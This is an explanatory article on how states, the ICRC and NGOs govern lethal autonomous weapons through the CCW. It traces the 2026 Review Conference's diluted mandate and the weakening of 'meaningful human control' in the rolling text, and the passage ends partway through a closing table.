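# How states, NGOs and treaty bodies govern autonomous weapons together

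## Autonomous weapons and the bodies that try to govern them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces already use several kinds. No treaty covers these weapons as a class, and governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether one should. The Red Cross, campaigners and researchers also attend. UN documents usually call the weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

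### How an autonomous weapon works

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) unveiled in the early 1990s, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area before it strikes. A crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship, and it flies to its search area, where a seeker scans for the emissions of air-defence radars. If a signal matches, the aircraft dives on the source and explodes, without anyone approving the individual strike. *HARPY* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and IAI advertises on its website that crews can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

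The target profile is the pattern the sensors must match. For the Harpy, it is a type of radar signal. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives other examples, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle.

Suppose a crew sends a Harpy towards a stretch of coast where it believes the enemy keeps four radars. The crew chooses the type of target, the area and the period. Which radar the munition hits, and when, depends on which of them is transmitting while it is overhead. The place of the strike is also uncertain, since a mobile radar may have moved by then. A homing missile leaves much less undecided. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, a missile for the same kind of target, and notes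 that a person directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight in which to find the radar.

Not every loitering munition is an AWS. Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) describes many models with cameras that let a soldier watch the picture, pick the target and guide the munition to it. The ICRC does count some much older and simpler devices, including landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, because they apply force when a sensor reading fits a profile. A weapon can therefore qualify without artificial intelligence. A drone that only navigates by itself falls outside the definition, as does software that suggests targets to a human commander.

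International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges those who plan an attack to aim only at combatants and military objectives, to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These obligations require judgements about particular circumstances, and the user of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) has to make them before knowing what the circumstances will be.

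How serious that problem is depends heavily on the target. The ICRC considers an attack with an AWS to begin at activation, though it acknowledges that not everyone agrees. On this reading, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This looks feasible for an air-defence radar, which remains a military objective whatever else changes. But a soldier can surrender or collapse wounded within seconds and so gain protection from attack, and a sensor may register much the same movement when someone lays down a rifle as when someone shoulders it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using an AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

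Militaries have so far tightly controlled their use of most of these weapons, with the exception of mines. According to the same position paper, they generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC worries that investment in swarms and offensive loitering munitions will erode these habits, and this is a large part of its case for new rules. States disagree about whether new rules are necessary. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia holds that existing IHL already governs the technology and the United States prefers voluntary norms, while a majority of governments at the November 2026 conference maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

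### The participants and their powers

The main forum for governing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 states parties. The convention itself contains general provisions, and its five protocols cover particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A binding CCW agreement on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol. Only the parties can open negotiations on a protocol or adopt one. They meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years.

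Most of the detailed work happens a level below, in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is open to any party, and other states, international organisations and NGOs may attend. According to the United Nations record of the parties' 2025 meeting, the group's mandate to the end of 2026 was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". The GGE can therefore draft and recommend, but it cannot turn its draft into law or decide whether the draft is for a treaty or for something weaker.

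The UN General Assembly has more members, 193 states, and covers more issues. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists issues that states have raised there but the GGE does not address, including human rights law, unintended escalation and the spread of the weapons. The Assembly can ask the secretary-general for reports, convene consultations and launch treaty negotiations. Its resolutions do not oblige states to give up a weapon, and it has no authority over the GGE. So far, the sponsors of its work on AWS have kept that work modest to avoid losing the mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum.

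Unlike an ordinary NGO, the ICRC has a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions, and military lawyers take its reading of IHL seriously. In the CCW, however, it is an observer and has no vote. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the critical elements of a binding instrument. On 24 November, three days after the Review Conference closed, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told a Security Council debate that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

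NGOs mostly work through Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The coalition has no formal power over any text, but it has members in many capitals and regularly tracks government positions. Halfway through the November conference, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave delegates a running count of those positions.

Research institutes provide analysis and places to meet. The UN has its own, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which opened a centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva in June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* welcomes the centre as a stable place for discussion but notes that it cannot replace talks between governments. SIPRI is independent of the UN. For their SIPRI study, Blanchard and Goussac interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group in confidence, which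 may be why they found more nuanced views than states express in public.

Companies build the weapons and know best what the sensors and software can do. The UN's description of who may attend CCW meetings has no category for companies. They have a more regular place at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments host outside the UN.

Arms control specialists and human rights lawyers use the term "treaty body" differently. In arms control, it means any organ that a weapons treaty sets up, such as a meeting of the states parties, a secretariat or an inspectorate. One example is the annual conference that runs the chemical weapons ban, whose sessions are governed by OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013). In human rights law, it means a committee of independent experts that monitors how states comply with a human rights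 treaty, as the Human Rights Committee does for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Neither meaning covers the UN's special rapporteurs, individual experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a theme, although a special rapporteur did much to start the debate on AWS.

### From the first warnings to the 2026 conference

Blanchard and Goussac trace most of this history.

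- 2010: Philip Alston, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warns the General Assembly about "lethal robotic technology" and asks for safety standards and testing.
- 2012: Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic call for a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons.
- 2013: Christof Heyns, Alston's successor, urges states to adopt national moratoriums. Brazil and France suggest the CCW as a forum, and its parties agree to convene experts.
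- 2014: The first CCW expert meeting on the subject takes place. Others follow until 2016.
- 2016: The Fifth Review Conference, in December, creates the GGE.
- 2019: The GGE adopts 11 guiding principles. Among other things, they affirm that IHL applies to AWS and that accountability cannot pass to machines.
- 2023: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AWS. The following year the secretary-general repeats a call for a treaty by 2026.
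- 2024: The GGE starts work on a "rolling text", its chair's successive drafts of possible elements.
- November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and gives the GGE two more years to draft.

The first NGO call for a treaty came fourteen years before that last entry. Blanchard and Goussac partly explain the slow start by arguing that the AWS of 2012 had caused no public outrage, so governments could treat the problem as one for the future. That seems right for the early years, but it explains less about the later ones, when the text existed and most of the disagreement was about whether to make it binding.

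### Consensus and majority voting

The CCW has always made decisions by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote unless one of the 128 state parties objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007), the minutes of the opening of the 2006 Review Conference, the president notes that the parties had proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote.

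Other arms treaties allow voting. The rules for meetings of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), require the parties to seek general agreement first. If that fails, each state has one vote. Decisions on substance need two-thirds of those present and voting, and procedural decisions need a simple majority. The General Assembly also votes, and Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions" and a simple majority for the rest.

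If all 128 CCW parties voted under the cluster munitions rule, 86 votes would carry a proposal. Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states would exceed that threshold, provided that enough of those states are CCW parties and that all the governments JURIST describes as merely "open to" negotiations would vote for them.

Just Security reports that many states regard consensus as a vital protection for their national security, which is why several major military powers want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have a respectable argument, since a vote cannot make the losing states join a treaty, and rules that leave out the countries that build these weapons might change little on the battlefield. Supporters of voting can answer that consensus doesn't guarantee participation either, and that it lets talks move only as fast as the most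 reluctant government allows.

### Degrees of participation

Taking part in a treaty process can mean at least five things: watching, speaking, proposing text, deciding, and checking compliance afterwards. The rules of the Arms Trade Treaty, which governs international sales of conventional arms, specify who may do some of these. UN agencies and the ICRC may attend its conferences as observers, make statements in plenary, receive official documents and submit written views. International NGO coalitions and industry associations may also observe, but the states parties make the decisions.

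The CCW has the same steps, but the lower ones are less secure than they look. According to the United Nations' guide to CCW sessions, *Meetings and documents*, NGOs and states outside the treaty may participate as observers, but this does not guarantee that they may speak whenever delegates do. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, reported that Russia argued observers should speak only in informal sessions. Another dispute over observer rights held up the agenda on the first morning of the 2026 conference.

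Proposing text is a separate step from speaking. An NGO can write a usable clause, but it advances in the GGE only if the chair or a delegation takes it up. Checking compliance is also separate from deciding the rules, and can't be neatly ranked above it. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty examine factories and stockpiles but have no vote on the rules they apply. A CCW party can veto a new protocol, though no one has the power to inspect its arsenal.

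Five questions bring out how one model of shared governance differs from another:

1. Who gets in? Entry may depend on ratifying a treaty, on accreditation or on the host's goodwill. The organisers of the REAIM summits, for instance, did not invite Russia.
2. Who drafts? The person who holds the pen decides which proposals the others have to argue against.
3. Who can block? It may be any single state, a third of those voting, or nobody.
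4. Who checks? Governments may report on themselves, inspect one another, or leave the job to an inspectorate, a committee of experts or NGOs with no official role.
5. What happens when a powerful state refuses? The rest can wait for it, weaken the text until it agrees, or go ahead without it.

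## How NGOs and other observers take part in the Geneva weapons talks

Observers can reliably attend the public meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but their right to speak is less secure, and they are usually not in the room when states settle the final wording. In November 2026, a dispute over speaking rights disrupted the opening of the conference that was due to decide on treaty negotiations. States made that decision in an all-night closed session.

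### Registration, seats and papers

The convention's Implementation Support Unit, a small secretariat, handles the practical arrangements for attendance. About three weeks before the parties' meeting on 12 November 2025, it circulated an aide-mémoire on how to attend, which UNODA lists on its page for the meeting.

The written rules provide specifically for NGOs. The United Nations rules of procedure for the conference that drafted the convention had one rule each for the ICRC, "Representatives of non-governmental organizations" and written statements. The United Nations rules of 2013 for the yearly conference on mines and booby traps have a similar layout. In those rules, Article 36 covers public and private meetings, and Articles 37 to 40 cover organisations with observer status at the UN, UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies, the ICRC, and NGOs. NGOs therefore attend under the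 rules, not merely as a favour from the host. But the rules also allow private meetings, which states often use.

States sit behind their nameplates, and observers usually sit behind the states. Whether observers may attend has not been the main dispute. Even the restrictive terms that Russia set in 2024 would have let NGOs attend official plenary meetings and "submit working documents", according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. A written paper is therefore one of the safer ways to put an argument before delegations, though no delegation has to answer it.

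NGOs and research institutes hold side events around the official sessions, often with a sympathetic government as co-host. Delegates can question engineers or military lawyers at some length there, but nothing from these events enters the official record.

### Speaking by custom

When observers may speak is much less certain and depends mostly on habit. The EU, which has no vote, has taken part as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, calls letting observer organisations take the floor a "long-standing practice". Løvold writes *Spoiler Alert*, a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group for international law. Because the forum works by consensus, the practice can last only as long as every party tolerates it.

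Russia's 2023 objection, reported by Varella and Acheson, came on the first day of the annual meeting, as the parties were confirming the rules of procedure. The objection covered UN agencies and the ICRC as well as NGOs. The timing gave Russia leverage, because an objection at that point holds up all later business.

A year later Russia set out its terms for NGO participation. NGOs could make statements "only once for each non-governmental entity" and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". They would speak in a special segment after the states had finished discussing every substantive item, when there would have been little left to influence. Russia argued that Chapter 10 of the rules, which covers observers, was very vague, and that observers had politicised earlier meetings. The parties ended up holding the whole meeting in informal mode, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal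 due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) recounts.

*Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) describes how the 2025 meeting, planned for three days, was cut to one, skipped its general debate and finished after 31 minutes. Observers therefore had no debate to join. Varella also thought it had been hard to find anyone willing to preside over the 2026 Review Conference. The Eastern European group gave up its turn to nominate a president, and the job eventually went to a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni.

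Russia's argument has some merit, because the rules do not plainly guarantee observers the right to speak on every agenda item. But the rules are vague enough to be read either strictly or generously, and three decades of practice favour the generous reading.

### Consultations with the chair

A chair can avoid some of this trouble by meeting observers separately. On 28 January 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), held an online consultation for states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society. The chair took them through the latest changes to the rolling text, and they responded (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

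Participants in such a meeting can debate the wording of a draft, which seldom happens when they read prepared statements in plenary. In one exchange, some participants objected to a paragraph that would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for work on countermeasures, calling it a loophole. The chair answered that the wording came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Others replied that the convention bans a whole set of weapons, and one added that the draft copied the convention's exception without the reporting and transparency duties that go with it.

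Still, the chair, In den Bosch, did not have to change the text. He urged delegations to look for solutions at this stage and not to raise new ideas or objections. Some observers wanted an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A later ICRC working paper listed that ban among the questions the experts had left open.

### Closed meetings and the people who report on them

States do their hardest bargaining in private. Before the Review Conference, Thöni and the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, held closed consultations with missions in Geneva. Schialer was due to chair the committee that would handle the mandate. The consultations began on 28 October and were to resume on 2 November. The drafting on the last night of the conference was also closed. Observers who want to influence such a meeting have to brief friendly delegations beforehand or speak to them in the corridor.

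NGOs also do much of the reporting on the talks for outsiders. Reaching Critical Will publishes its *CCW Report* during meetings and keeps an archive of statements and documents, for instance on its page *Seventh CCW Review Conference*. These help governments with small missions and journalists in other countries follow the talks. The UN publishes transcripts of public sessions, but they are rough. One from the United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 records the experts as agreeing on measures "to address loss", where the speaker evidently meant LAWS.

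Closed meetings have no such transcript. The final document of the Review Conference neither names the states that objected nor gives their reasons, as the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) points out. Much of what outsiders know about who opposed which word comes from journalists and campaigners with sources in the meetings.

Those campaigners want a treaty, and their reports reflect that. Reaching Critical Will, for example, wrote in 2024 that Russia had taken the meeting "hostage". Their accounts of motives deserve some caution, as does anything based on delegates' hallway remarks. The official document confirms their accounts on the points it covers, such as the missing agenda and the wording of the final mandate.

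### The observer dispute of November 2026

By November 2026 Russia's terms had become stricter. The parties to the protocol on explosive remnants of war held their annual conference on Thursday the 12th, and the parties to the protocol on mines and booby traps held theirs the next day. According to Løvold, Russia would accept the agenda, the rules of procedure and the organisation of work at both conferences only if the other parties restricted when observers could speak. Observers would have to speak in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted an assurance that the entire segment "will be stopped" if any state party flagged a breach.

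Suppose six observers are on the list and the EU, speaking second, condemns the invasion of Ukraine. One complaint from Russia would end the segment. The ICRC and three NGOs further down the list would lose their turns because of what the EU said.

Russia's real target was the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war and which, Russia complained, "continued to abuse its status as an observer". The EU had less to lose than the other observers because all 27 of its members are parties to the convention, and any of them can ask for the floor and make the same point. The ICRC and the NGOs have no members with that right.

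Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called the conditions "a prospective veto" on observers' statements. Germany and other EU states objected that a single delegation would be taking over the president's powers. The United Kingdom said that having observers speak at the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States, which agreed with Russia in resisting a treaty, disagreed with it on observers and objected to the terms, as did Panama.

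Neither conference adopted an agenda. The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda too, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

The parties worked around the dispute without settling it. The talks went off camera, and states discussed autonomous weapons without an agreed agenda. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the conference adopted neither its agenda nor its rules of procedure. The parties could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and they dropped the preamble to the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The same dispute can start again at the next meeting, since Russia did not get its segment into the rules and the observers' customary practice was not confirmed.

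### The competing mandates

Governments had been putting forward rival plans since October. In an early one, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed an expert group, open to all parties, that would negotiate a new protocol in three sessions during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). In a working paper of 13 November, the seven argued that states should deal with the remaining disagreements in the negotiations rather than repeat the same discussions.

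On 23 October Schialer circulated a slower version that kept the protocol but allowed two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots insisted on one year and called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

The United States answered on 4 November with a working paper calling for a non-binding document. It said states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

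| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 days a year |
| Adopted in November | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

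According to Løvold, Russia and the United States had both made clear that they preferred open-ended "discussions" to negotiations and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol. Jurist reports that Russia also cited an earlier working paper in which it had asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The pro-treaty states differed in what they asked for. Norway wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", while Egypt stressed a fixed timeframe. Belagium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. Their strongest argument was a 29 October vote in New York, where the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia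 and the United States voted no, and China abstained.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the conference week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last two days.

By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which UN drafters use to mark words that states have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The purpose of the new text had also been narrowed, so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

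On Friday afternoon, the screen in the closed meeting showed a new version that provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting "negotiations" of any kind.

The majority then made one concession after another to bring Russia and the United States on board:

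- The "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol".
- The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
- The presumption went, which left "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
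- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

The talks ended shortly before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting.

The majority had already given up the protocol, and with it any commitment to binding rules, by the time the 2:00 text went up. In the last hour and a half, states argued over whether they could say they were "negotiating" at all, though 163 governments had voted for that word three weeks earlier.

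### The mandate until 2028

The parties' decision requires the Group of Governmental Experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The experts will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

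日本時事新聞 gives the timetable from the final document. The group meets for ten days a year. In 2027 it meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the parties at their meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the report is due at their meeting in 2028. Ten days of talks cost an estimated $348,700. The Implementation Support Unit gets one extra full-time post for the added work.

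Officials presented this as progress. Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one might see the glass as half empty. They have a point, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself rather than only its elements, and allows two years instead of three. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it called the overwhelming support for negotiations a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate". By the coalition's own earlier standard, states should have rejected it, but as an observer the coalition had no vote.

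The lost word probably matters less than the lost protocol. Even with a mandate to negotiate a treaty, Russia could have refused the finished text in 2028, because the parties adopt protocols by consensus too. But under Schialer's plan, the experts would have worked on a draft treaty from the first day, and an opponent would have had to reject it as a treaty. Now the experts must also agree unanimously to recommend that their text be binding, so a state that dislikes the idea can stop it in the expert group, before the parties have a treaty to consider.

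### One objection against 86 votes

Under consensus, one party can block a proposal. If decisions instead required a two-thirds majority and all 128 parties voted, a proposal would need 86 votes to pass, so blocking it would take 43.

The pro-treaty side probably had 86 parties, but its own figures leave some doubt. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states halfway through the conference, which would be enough only if at most twelve of them were outside the convention. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, of which 66 were CCW parties. If the 98 included a similar proportion of non-parties, about 86 to 91 were parties, which leaves little margin. The governments that were only open to a binding instrument make that margin even less certain.

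The vote in New York allows a firmer estimate. Of the UN's 193 members, 30 did not vote yes. Even if all 30 are CCW parties, the worst case for the treaty's supporters, about 96 parties voted for negotiations. This count leaves out the Holy See and Palestine, which are CCW parties but not UN members. More than two-thirds of the parties had therefore endorsed "negotiations", the word dropped from the mandate at 3:30 in the morning. The vote does not prove that two-thirds supported a treaty, because the resolution referred to "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding.

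Other counts of state support measure different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the coalition's monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, tracks support for using the experts' text as a basis for talks, which stood at 42 states in September 2025. The organisation also lists 130 countries in favour of a new treaty in general. None of these figures translates directly into a number of CCW votes.

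### What consensus buys

In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted by 日本時事新聞, Japan argued that in a severe security environment rules work only if states make them by consensus, and that all the relevant countries must take part, including those with advanced technology. The newspaper adds that if China, Russia and the United States stay outside a protocol, it will bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons.

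Some evidence supports deciding by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its report by consensus, including a set of elements that neither the United States nor Russia blocked. A majority vote could not have produced that result. Both countries are also committed, on paper, to two more years of work on a text.

The reply is that military powers can use their place in the talks to strip the text of substance. An article by Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, which Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". This makes the system "vulnerable to strategic exploitation", because anyone can gain leverage by withholding agreement. Events in November support Issar's argument. Russia used this power over both a speaking slot for observers and the mandate, and the parties could not settle either issue by vote.

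History supports calling consensus among the parties an "aspiration". The president of the 2006 Review Conference was describing their habits when noting that they had never taken a decision by vote. For the GGE, however, consensus is a written obligation, which its new mandate repeats. The parties have in effect turned a custom into a rule for the body that does the drafting, but observers still speak only by custom.

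The case for consensus also omits the fact that a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. A government that dislikes a protocol can stay out, so it doesn't need a veto to avoid unwanted obligations. The veto also lets it stop other states from making a CCW protocol among themselves.

That seems to me the weak point in the national security argument. The September report has some value because consensus is a good way to find out what rivals already accept. But it is a poor way to make rules that go further than the most reluctant military power wants. Some treaty supporters already want an alternative. Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW.

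## How civil society proposals become treaty text

Two ideas from NGOs and the ICRC entered the rolling text of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the British NGO Article 36, became the text's requirement for human judgement and control. The two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, gave the text its structure. Both ideas became weaker, partly over two years of drafting and partly on the last night of the GGE's session in September 2026.

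### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36 began circulating the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a short paper on British policy that asked the UK to commit to such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt without understanding what will happen next. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later listed the requirements for such control in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a paper for a CCW expert meeting. The technology would have to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users would need accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the context, and enough time to judge and intervene. Someone would have to be accountable.

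Several governments were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first expert meeting in 2014. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile used it in a formal working paper that proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure such control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, which are selecting and attacking targets.

The United States preferred the word "judgment" to "control". The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides to launch a weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the weapon back, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene after launch.

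Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's chair, put "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into the November 2024 version of the rolling text. In its comments on that version, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, the NGO Article 36 called the link between such control and legal compliance central to the whole text and urged states to keep it. But "context-appropriate" had replaced "meaningful", and it leaves open how much control people need and when. In May 2025 the chair asked delegations about this, including whether the term allows people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By then the chair had also changed the order to "judgement and control".

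The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains a general statement that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
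- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself

Much of this would satisfy Article 36, but the rolling text narrows the purpose of control to complying with the law. Campaigners also want control for moral reasons, because they object to letting a machine decide to kill even when the strike would be lawful. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warned that concentrating on legal compliance risked playing down this broader importance.

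The wording changed once more in the final week. On 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked delegates to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Three days later, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment". On a literal reading, this wording requires only the judgment to be human. Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

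### The two tiers

The ICRC recommended two prohibitions in its May 2021 paper, *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. States would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, for example to objects that are military objectives by nature. They would also limit the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use these weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off.

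*New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, proposed prohibiting systems that lack meaningful human control or target people, and setting positive obligations for all other systems. In July 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a version of this structure that governments with large arms industries could support. It would outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions, but it left out the ban on targeting people. The Netherlands later chaired the GGE and wrote its working draft, known as the rolling text.

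In the November 2024 version, Article 36 found both a duty to ensure control and a prohibition that applied where control was missing. In *Code and Conflict*, a paper for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Elizabeth Minor (2025) noted that several NATO members had responded positively to these two tiers. She is now head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, so this is an advocate's reading, but it fits the 2022 paper.

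The prohibition based on control was gone by December 2025. The remaining bans covered attacks on civilians and weapons that IHL already forbids, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. One ban resembled the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. It forbade using a system whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", a qualification that tied the ban to existing law. The structure still had two tiers, but the upper one now mostly repeated rules states had long accepted.

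The United States had questioned the logic of such bans years earlier. Its statement to the GGE, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), asked whether people were worried about a type of weapon or about how forces use it. It gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The US military classifies the missile as semi-autonomous when the operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but the same missile could count as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks. A ban on the missile would forbid both uses. This objection works against a ban on a category of hardware, but less well against the ICRC's proposal, which covers weapons "designed or used" in a certain way and so can forbid one use and allow the other.

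The limit on targets weakened before it disappeared. The November 2024 text would have confined autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The December 2025 text used "military objects" instead, which is not the established legal term and drops the words "by nature". The draft report of July 2026 had no such restriction. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the example of a civilian bus to show why the restriction matters. Unlike a tank, a bus can become a military objective by use while soldiers ride in it, then lose that status. If it has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes, the weapon hits a protected object.

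The ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored and for a new paragraph banning weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It argued that without such additions, the text would merely restate international humanitarian law.

### What the September report lost

The requirements for the technology itself are the easiest to trace from the first NGO paper to the end, because they depend on a few distinctive words.

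| Document | Wording on control | Qualities the weapon must have |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 papers, 2013 and 2016 | "Meaningful human control" | Predictable, reliable, transparent |
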